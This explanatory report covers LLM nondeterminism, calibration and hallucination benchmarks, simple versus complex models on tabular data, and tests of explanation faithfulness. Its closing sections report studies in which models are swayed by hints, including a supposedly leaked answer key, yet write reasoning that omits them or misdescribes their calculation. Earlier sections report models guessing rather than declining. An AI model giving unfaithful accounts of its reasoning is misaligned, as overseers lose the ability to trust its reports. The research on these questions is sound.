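The order of the sums changes from one run to the next mainly because the number of other people using the system changes. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, although the content of other users' requests does not affect it. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel and may finish them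 in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time.

The researchers rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix slows the system down, and in a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work.

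The fix does not guarantee the same answer on different equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can change a model's answers. The problem is worst in models that write out a long chain of thought, where a tiny rounding difference early on can change the reasoning and the answer.

Rounding matters most when no token is much more likely than the others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of chip and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but almost none near 0 or 1. The softmax formula helps explain this. With two tokens to choose from, a change of 0.01 in the gap between their scores moves a probability of 50% by 0.25 percentage points, but one of 99% by only 0.01 points.

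Variation between runs makes a model harder to test, but engineers understand its causes and can largely remove it. Removing it does not make the model easier to interpret. The 1,000 identical answers about Feynman, for example, are as hard to explain as the 80 different ones.

### What a calibrated forecast tells a reader

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a chance of rain on each of 100 days:

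| Forecast | Number of days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

The first and last columns match, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But it rained on 34 of the 100 days, so somebody who said "34%" every morning would also be perfectly calibrated, without knowing anything about the weather on a particular day. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a language model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass the paper's calibration test without any knowledge of the language.

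The Brier score does distinguish between the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.156 and the second 0.224.

Both measures use only the forecasts and the outcomes, so neither reveals a forecaster's reasons. One forecaster might arrive at a 70% chance of rain by measuring air pressure, and another by counting the people who leave home with an umbrella. If both are calibrated, their records could look exactly the same. A reader who knows that a forecaster is calibrated knows how often to expect rain after a 70% forecast, but not why the forecaster chose 70% today or what would have changed the forecast.

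Next-token probabilities are even harder to interpret, because they measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true. For example, a model asked where Feynman was born might split its probability between "Queens" and "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the split reflects uncertainty about how to word the answer, not about where he was born.

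### Confidence stated in words

Companies often restrict access to their models' token probabilities, so many users can only ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested such numbers in 15 models with 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic and the exact wording of well-known books, and some had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

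Each question had four options, so a person who guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of about 0.19. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest at the time.

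ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. But that conclusion depends on a comparison between the two leaders, whose scores are the same to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, as the two weather forecasters show. Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper calls the best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question. The poor scores of the five weakest models are better evidence that a model can answer reasonably well and still misjudge how often it is right.

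*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were right more often when they reported higher confidence, but that their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task. In the easiest version of one test, which accepted answers up to 20 years off, models reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. As the permitted error shrank, they became more overconfident. Small models do much worse; according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), those with 3 to 9 billion weights report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

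One explanation is that a model generates a stated confidence the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence without learning how often they are right when they do. Models tend to round to the nearest 5%, as people do, which fits this view.

A model's activations may contain better information about whether its answer is correct than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was correct. The direction for stated confidence was almost at right angles to it. Two quantities stored in separate directions can still rise and fall together, so this does not prove that they are unrelated. However, the researchers made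 the stated numbers considerably more accurate by adjusting them to match the internal estimate, so the original numbers had not fully reflected it. A specialist with access to the activations can therefore get a better estimate than a user who asks the model how confident it is.

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

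The paper traces them to both main stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, the paper's mathematics implies the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these mistakes, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

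Good calibration does not prevent such errors, and at this stage it helps produce them. If a calibrated model has learned that a date comes next but has no information about someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over all 365 days. The software then picks one day at random, and the user sees a definite date without its probability of 1 in 365.

The second stage of training turns the model into an assistant, and developers could use it to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. But most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

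"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes that tests should state how confident a model needs to be before it answers, and penalise mistakes accordingly. A correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline, because answering would lose one point on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2).

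This second stage can also make calibration worse. In OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which the paper reprints, the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions without multiple-choice options (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

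The figures for autumn 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
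| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

The rate is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all the questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies to the other 42%. Out of 100 questions, it got about 58 right and 5 wrong and declined 37. The company's overall score for the test is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, with about 65 right, 17 wrong and 17 declined. It was right somewhat more often than Gemini 4 Carbon, but wrong nearly four times as often.

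The rate is also an imperfect measure of guessing. If a model learned a false claim from its training data and repeats it with a high internal estimate of being correct, the test counts the answer the same as a wild guess.

The large differences between developers suggest that guessing depends partly on how they train their models. The guessing rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but the newer GPT-6.2 models guess slightly more often than Astra. A user who switches models may see equally fluent answers and be unable to tell that one model declines far more often when it lacks the facts.

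### Readable models that give probabilities

Probability alone does not make a model opaque. Logistic regression, the simple statistical method behind the lender's scorecard, outputs probabilities, but a person can read its weights and see exactly how it reached 73%. Probabilistic outputs are harder to interpret when the model is too large to follow and the user sees only a sampled text.

The scorecard gives its user the probability of the event the lender cares about. A chatbot's user gets one text out of a vast number of possible ones. Even with only three possible tokens at each step, there are about 5 × 10^47 texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can list them all with their probabilities. The best a user can do is ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up, treating different wordings of the same answer as one.

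Repeating a question can easily fail to reveal a rare answer, which is a serious problem when that answer is the one that matters. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one out of every 1,000 answers to a certain question, and a patient acts on it. An investigator who asks the same question 20 times has a 98% chance of never seeing that advice, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the deployer had recorded the token probabilities, the investigator could check whether the advice was an unlikely draw or the most likely output. Explaining why the model assigned that advice any appreciable probability would still require tracing those probabilities back through the network.

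## Comparisons of simple and complex models on the same task

Many people assume that a model simple enough to read would make more mistakes than an opaque one. Researchers can test this by training simple and complex models on the same data and comparing their errors on cases not used in training.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that neural networks and other complex models often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. In her work on problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes decision that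 required a black box, meaning a model too complicated or too secret for people to understand.

One of these projects aimed to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some more than a century old. On a fixed version of the data, the methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and fixing these mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the method did. This is one researcher's account of her own project, but it suggests that tests on fixed datasets can underrate readable models.

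*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Some of these models are generalized additive models, which have a curve for each input and add up the values read from the curves. A scorecard that includes age in years has to add the same amount for every year, whereas a curve can let the risk of rearrest fall with age and then level off. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described a conflict between simplicity and accuracy. Rudin thinks he saw one because he was considering only linear models and decision trees built by a crude method from 1984.

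### Many good models for one dataset

Breiman also observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after the Japanese film. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) define the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose error on a dataset is within a chosen margin of the lowest error.

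Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers:

| Kind of borrower | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, old account | 40 | 4 |
| New account only | 20 | 9 |
| Missed payment only | 20 | 11 |
| Both | 20 | 16 |

A rule can predict "default" or "no default" for each of the four kinds of borrower, so there are 16 possible rules. The best one predicts default for everyone who missed a payment, and it is wrong about 26 borrowers. Predicting default only for people with both warning signs gives 28 errors, as does predicting it for people with at least one. All the other rules make at least 30 errors. If the margin is two percentage points, the Rashomon set contains the first three rules, and the best one uses only one input.

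Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Finding a complicated model that works well therefore does not show that the task requires one.

### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argue that Rashomon sets are often large because the data are noisy. Noise here means random variation in the outcome that cannot be predicted from the inputs. For example, two people of the same age with the same criminal record may leave prison on the same day, and only one may find a job.

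Noise makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and a simple one in 8%. If chance then reverses the outcome in a fifth of all cases, the complex model's error rate rises to 23% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) and the simple model's to 24.8%, so the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8. Noise also makes the error rates harder to measure. With 1,000 test cases, a measured rate is typically off by about 0.7 points without the noise and 1.3 points with it.

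The argument in the paper is that noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models are more likely to fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. An analyst who checks the models on held-back data will notice this and switch to a simpler type, such as decision trees with fewer questions. Within that simpler type, a larger fraction of the possible models are nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler model is likely to be good enough.

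The researchers proved parts of this mathematically and tested it on real data. When they added noise to four datasets, the decision trees that worked best had fewer questions. In 19 datasets, simpler types of model contained a larger fraction of good models. In 12 datasets, the number of good trees generally rose as the researchers added noise. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments. They also acknowledge that their results for yes-or-no predictions consider only whether each prediction is right, not how confident the model was.

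The argument implies that a simpler model is likely to exist, but that model may still be too big to read. A collection of 100 decision trees is simpler than one of 1,000, but nobody can take in either. The amount of noise also depends on what data the lender records. If the lender starts collecting bank transactions, some defaults that seemed random may become predictable, and a complex model may predict them better than a simple one.

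### Predicting rearrest

The best-known example in this debate is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, another rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

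Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms that have only three entries.

This comparison is limited evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin herself thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. It shows that a secret model can fail to beat a public one, which is more about secrecy than the opacity of machine learning. Rudin cites separate studies for a more relevant claim, that standard machine learning methods and readable ones predict rearrest about equally well.

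She also gives an example of a points system that predicts rearrest within three years. Four facts about a person's age and past arrests add a point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A score of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 1 means 50%, and 4 means 95.3%. A computer chose both the facts and the points, but a person can work out the result by hand.

### Credit, health and other tables

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a newer and broader benchmark, tested 16 types of model on 51 datasets with 500 to 250,000 training rows. The researchers chose these datasets from 1,053, rejecting the others for reasons such as being duplicates or not representing a real prediction task. One of these types was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalized additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

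For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers measured the AUC. In lending, this is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the best results for each type of model on seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
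| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Diabetes | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Blood transfusion service | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Customer churn | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the three credit datasets, the EBM came within 0.004 of the best complex model. On the diabetes data, logistic regression was 0.012 behind, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 between splits of the data. These results support Rudin, as long as "simple" includes models that fit curves. Logistic regression did clearly worse on credit card defaults, and both readable models were well behind on the coupon data. The largest gaps were in physical measurements with little random error. For predictions of the noise an aircraft wing section makes, the typical error was 4.74 for linear regression, 1.94 for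 the EBM and 1.07 for the best complex model.

Rankings can make small differences look large. TabArena gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91% of contests. The top model in 2025, a neural network, had 1,569 points, the EBM had 1,292 and the linear models had 919. The neural network should therefore beat the EBM on about five out of six datasets, but a win by 0.002 counts as much as a win by 0.2.

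The benchmark also allows methods that make simple models harder to read. By default, it averages eight versions of most models, each trained on a different part of the data. A single logistic regression is a scorecard, but the average of the probabilities from eight scorecards is harder to explain. However, Erickson and colleagues did not let anyone study the data and construct better inputs, which is how Rudin's team improved its predictions for the power grid.

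Other comparisons give mixed results. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBMs ranked above XGBoost across a set of regression datasets. XGBoost is a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug research tasks in which opaque collections of models were slightly more accurate than readable ones.

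### Foundation models for tables

The strongest new competitors are foundation models for tables, large neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables. The German company Prior Labs trained its model, TabPFN, mainly on artificial tables. A lender would give TabPFN a table of past loans and the new applications, and it would predict which applicants would default without changing its weights. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version with 220 million weights.

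Prior Labs reports that every method in TabArena's top ten is now a foundation model or an automated system that combines many models. TabPFN-3.5 has a rating of 1,866, compared with 1,404 for tuned LightGBM, a leading method similar to XGBoost. At those ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat LightGBM about 93% of the time. The company's tables do not include EBMs or linear models, but EBMs already trailed LightGBM in 2025, so readable models probably lose to the leaders more often now than they did then.

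The newest models do not perform best on every task. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark that includes harder conditions, such as making predictions for a hospital that was not in the training data. Open foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but carefully tuned older methods did better on larger tables and on data from new groups. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 narrowed these gaps but still trailed tuned ordinary neural networks. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), another model, Kumo-Tabular, led on the benchmark's 103 randomly split datasets by November 2026. All of these comparisons are between complex models, so whichever performs best is still hard for the user to interpret.

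Extra complexity has brought little benefit in some medical tests. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared an earlier version of TabPFN with 12 older methods on 12 tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients. On ten of the tasks, the best older method won, and most differences in AUC were within 0.02. That method was always a collection of trees. Logistic regression and single decision trees were included but never came first, so the study is better evidence of how new complex models compare with old ones than of how well readable models perform.

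A smaller study, *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, directly compared three models using the same ten inputs. TabPFN had an average AUC of 0.822, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) 0.787 and logistic regression 0.728. The gap of 0.094 between TabPFN and logistic regression could matter to patients, but the sample was small and the scores varied widely between parts of the data.

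### Images and open-ended text

For raw photographs and open-ended writing, nobody has a simple model that comes close to a large neural network. Rudin attributes this to the low noise in these problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model that finds the right pattern can be right nearly every time. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also describes an exception to the argument from noise, in which a complicated function determines the outcome exactly.

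Images are also harder for simple models because the brightness of a pixel means almost nothing alone, while "number of missed payments" means the same thing for every borrower. If a chair moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes, but a scorecard with one weight per pixel would still apply its weights to the chair's old position. Neural networks avoid this problem by combining pixels into edges, curves and larger parts. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare a new image with past cases, but she grants that interpretability is harder to define for images.

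Her explanation fits text less well. The next token is partly a matter of chance, since a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways, but a simple model still won't work because the next token can depend on so much of the earlier text. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a table of how often each token follows each other token would have 62.5 billion entries. A person could look up any entry, but the table would leave out everything before the last token.

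### Simple types of model that are hard to read

Even on tabular data, a simple type of model is not always transparent. Rudin accepts that a large model can still explain single cases briefly. For example, a rejected applicant's case follows only one path through a huge decision tree. But to find out whether a missed payment always counts against an applicant, somebody would have to compare paths across the whole tree. And if the tree has 4,096 end points and the lender trained it on 10,000 loans, each end point has only two or three loans behind it on average, so a path that is easy to follow may still lead to a prediction that reflects chance.

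EBMs can have a similar problem. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that their terms for pairs of inputs are often too irregular in shape for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. He replaced these terms with single smooth bumps. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and close in accuracy to models with the irregular terms. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) limited the number of parts directly. On 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial, his model's average AUC was within 0.014 of that of tuned collections of trees, and it had 14 to 28 times fewer parts. EBMs were slightly more accurate but much larger.

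A regression is hard to interpret when its inputs overlap. Suppose a model includes a borrower's debt in March and in April, in thousands of dollars, and the two are nearly always equal. The formulas 2 × March, March + April, and 10 × March − 8 × April then fit the data equally well. If the debt is 3 in both months, each formula gives 6. But April's weight is 0 in the first formula, 1 in the second and −8 in the third, so if the debt rises to 4 in April, they give 6, 7 and −2. A regression with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs that might overlap like this. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin explained that an input that is important in one good model may be unimportant in another, so she recommends examining the whole Rashomon set of good models.

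An input can also have a large weight without having any association with the outcome. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Suppose some of the missed payments on borrowers' records are really the bank's own mistakes, and that borrowers go on to miss as many payments next year as they truly missed this year:

| Borrower | Recorded missed payments | Bank mistakes | Missed next year |
|---|---|---|---|
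| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The number of payments missed next year always equals the recorded number minus the bank's mistakes, so the weights are +1 and −1. The bank's mistakes do not predict anything alone, since borrowers with no mistakes on their records and borrowers with two both miss one payment on average next year. The mistakes matter only because they correct the recorded number, so the −1 does not mean that bank mistakes make people more reliable. Without the mistakes as an input, the model would make the same prediction for B and C.

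Leaving out such inputs to make a model easier to read can therefore make it less accurate. Krishnamoorthy warns that many readable methods start by discarding inputs that have no individual link with the outcome. That step would discard the bank's mistakes as an input here, and it would discard both inputs to "exclusive or".

### Equally good models that disagree about a person

The three rules in the lender's Rashomon set differ by at most two errors in 100 borrowers, but the predictions for 40 of those borrowers depend on which rule the lender picks. Two of the three rules predict default for someone with a missed payment and an old account, and only one predicts it for someone with a new account and no missed payment.

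Noise makes such disagreement more likely. Two rules that are each wrong in 2% of cases can disagree about at most 4% of people, but two that are each wrong in 28% can disagree about as many as 56%. In most of the datasets that Semenova and colleagues tested, adding noise increased the average disagreement between good models. So on the noisy data where a simple model is most likely to do well, the choice of model can also decide what happens to a particular person. A rejected applicant can read the lender's rule and see that it applies, but can't tell from it why the lender chose that rule over another that was about as accurate and would have approved the loan.

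Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. These reports would show whether the black box is more accurate, but not whether anyone understands the alternatives, because the benchmarks score predictions and researchers usually judge readability by a model's type or number of parts. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a study of real policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that models designed to be interpretable were not inherently easier to explain.

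## Tests of whether explanations match what the model did

Developers often add explanations for people to models whose workings nobody can read. One common kind is an attribution, which is calculated after the model produces an output and assigns each input a share of it. A lender might use one to show a rejected applicant which inputs counted most against them. Language models also produce explanations in words, most often as a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

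Any of these explanations can be clear and convincing without being faithful to what the model computed. To test faithfulness, researchers change something, such as the input, the weights or the explanation itself, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME explains a single output by fitting a simple model that approximates the complex one near that input. It makes many altered copies of the input and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

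The counting network, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose both inputs are on, so the output is 0. If each changed input halves how much a version counts, the original counts as 1, the two versions with one input off as 0.5 each, and the version with both off as 0.25. The best-fitting sum then has a weight of −0.33 on each input, which correctly suggests that switching either one off would raise the output. But if each change cuts the count to a tenth, the weights are −0.82, and if all four versions count equally, the weights are zero. The explanation therefore depends on how much the changed versions count, which is not a property of the network.

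Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The method starts from a comparison case, here both inputs off, and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when its turn comes. Because the change can depend on the order, the method averages over all possible orders:

| Order of switching on | Credit to *x*1 | Credit to *x*2 |
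|---|---|---|
| *x*1, then *x*2 | +1 | −1 |
| *x*2, then *x*1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Each input gets zero because the output is the same as in the comparison case. Switching off either input would change the output, so a zero doesn't mean that the input made no difference. If the comparison case had *x*1 on and *x*2 off, *x*2 would get −1 and *x*1 would get zero.

Twenty inputs can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so software such as SHAP has to estimate the Shapley values. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes SHAP as rigorous but slow and LIME as faster but less precise. Earlier work used SHAP to compare the words that influenced a model's decision with the words that influenced its stated explanation, but could handle only about 100 examples. A variant of LIME allowed the same comparison on tens of thousands.

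### Checking attributions

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed an early check for methods that highlight parts of an image. The check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases everything the network learned, so the highlights should change. If they hardly change, they reflect the image rather than the network. Méloux and colleagues' warning about plausible explanations of random networks is based on the same idea.

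An explanation that passes this check can still mislead. If the weight on *h*2 in the counting network is changed from −2 to 0, the network simply adds its inputs, and both Shapley values rise from 0 to 1. The values therefore respond to the weights, even though the two zeros for the original network can mislead readers.

Explanation methods also contradict one another. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that this leaves practitioners with little evidence about which method to trust. It proposes training networks so that the methods agree more, but methods that agree can still share a fault. Two methods can also disagree without either having failed,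 because they measure different things. For the counting network, LIME's −0.33 describes the effect of small changes, while the Shapley value of zero is an input's share of the total change from the comparison case.

A more direct test deletes parts of the input. If an attribution ranks the words in a prompt correctly, deleting the top-ranked words should change the output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applied these and two other tests of faithfulness to LIME, to a form of Shapley values and to several other methods. It covered six language models but only seven prompts, which is too few to settle which method is best. Deletion can also miss the influence of inputs, as Shapley values can. In the counting network, switching off both inputs at once leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter.

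### Attributions for language models

A language model's answer depends on both the prompt and the text the model has already written. An attribution method that considers only the prompt's direct effect on the answer misses its indirect effect through the reasoning in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced the indirect effects too, in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. This did better in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average, and by 16% on mathematics problems. Tracing the reasoning is evidently better than ignoring it, but the resulting explanations could still be inaccurate.

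SHAP did less well in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). The researchers took 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a language model, changed the strength of each inside the model, and compared the effects with the SHAP attributions. The correlation was 0.26 for how much each feature mattered, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was close to zero for whether a feature pushed the output up or down, compared with 0.41 for the weights of a linear classifier. A reader of these SHAP values would get a rough idea of which features mattered, but could not rely on them to tell whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

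Some comparisons measure whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three methods on a small model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the output. Integrated gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, came out best because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". A method based on the model's attention weights often highlighted punctuation. If the model did rely on punctuation, a method that correctly showed this would have scored worse.

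### Why reasoning text can differ from the calculation

A language model's explanation of its reasoning, like its stated confidence, is generated text. The model's training data contains many descriptions of addition as adding the digits and carrying the one, so the model can write that description whether or not it computes the sum that way. Ordinary training rewards likely text and correct answers, and a model can produce both without describing its calculation accurately.

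*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a table of remembered sums, with features for adding "something near 36" to something near 60, and other parts did a calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits and left out the remembered sums.

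Sometimes a reader can see without any tools that an explanation doesn't match what the model did. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have reached the right one in a way it didn't write down.

Many researchers have nevertheless treated a model's chain of thought as a record of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and about 22% relied on the text in this way for their methods or safety claims. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

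### Hints that change an answer

In the most common test of a chain of thought, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently caused the change, so a complete account of the reasoning should mention it.

In an early test in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints to models trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

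Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in two ways, first with a single language model as judge and then with a keyword search backed up by a panel of three models. These are the results for six of the models:

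| Model | Keywords and panel | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one measure and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the single judge, nearly double the rate Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The percentage therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Models acknowledged the supposed leak of the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a false claim that they had chosen the same answer earlier in only 35.5%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

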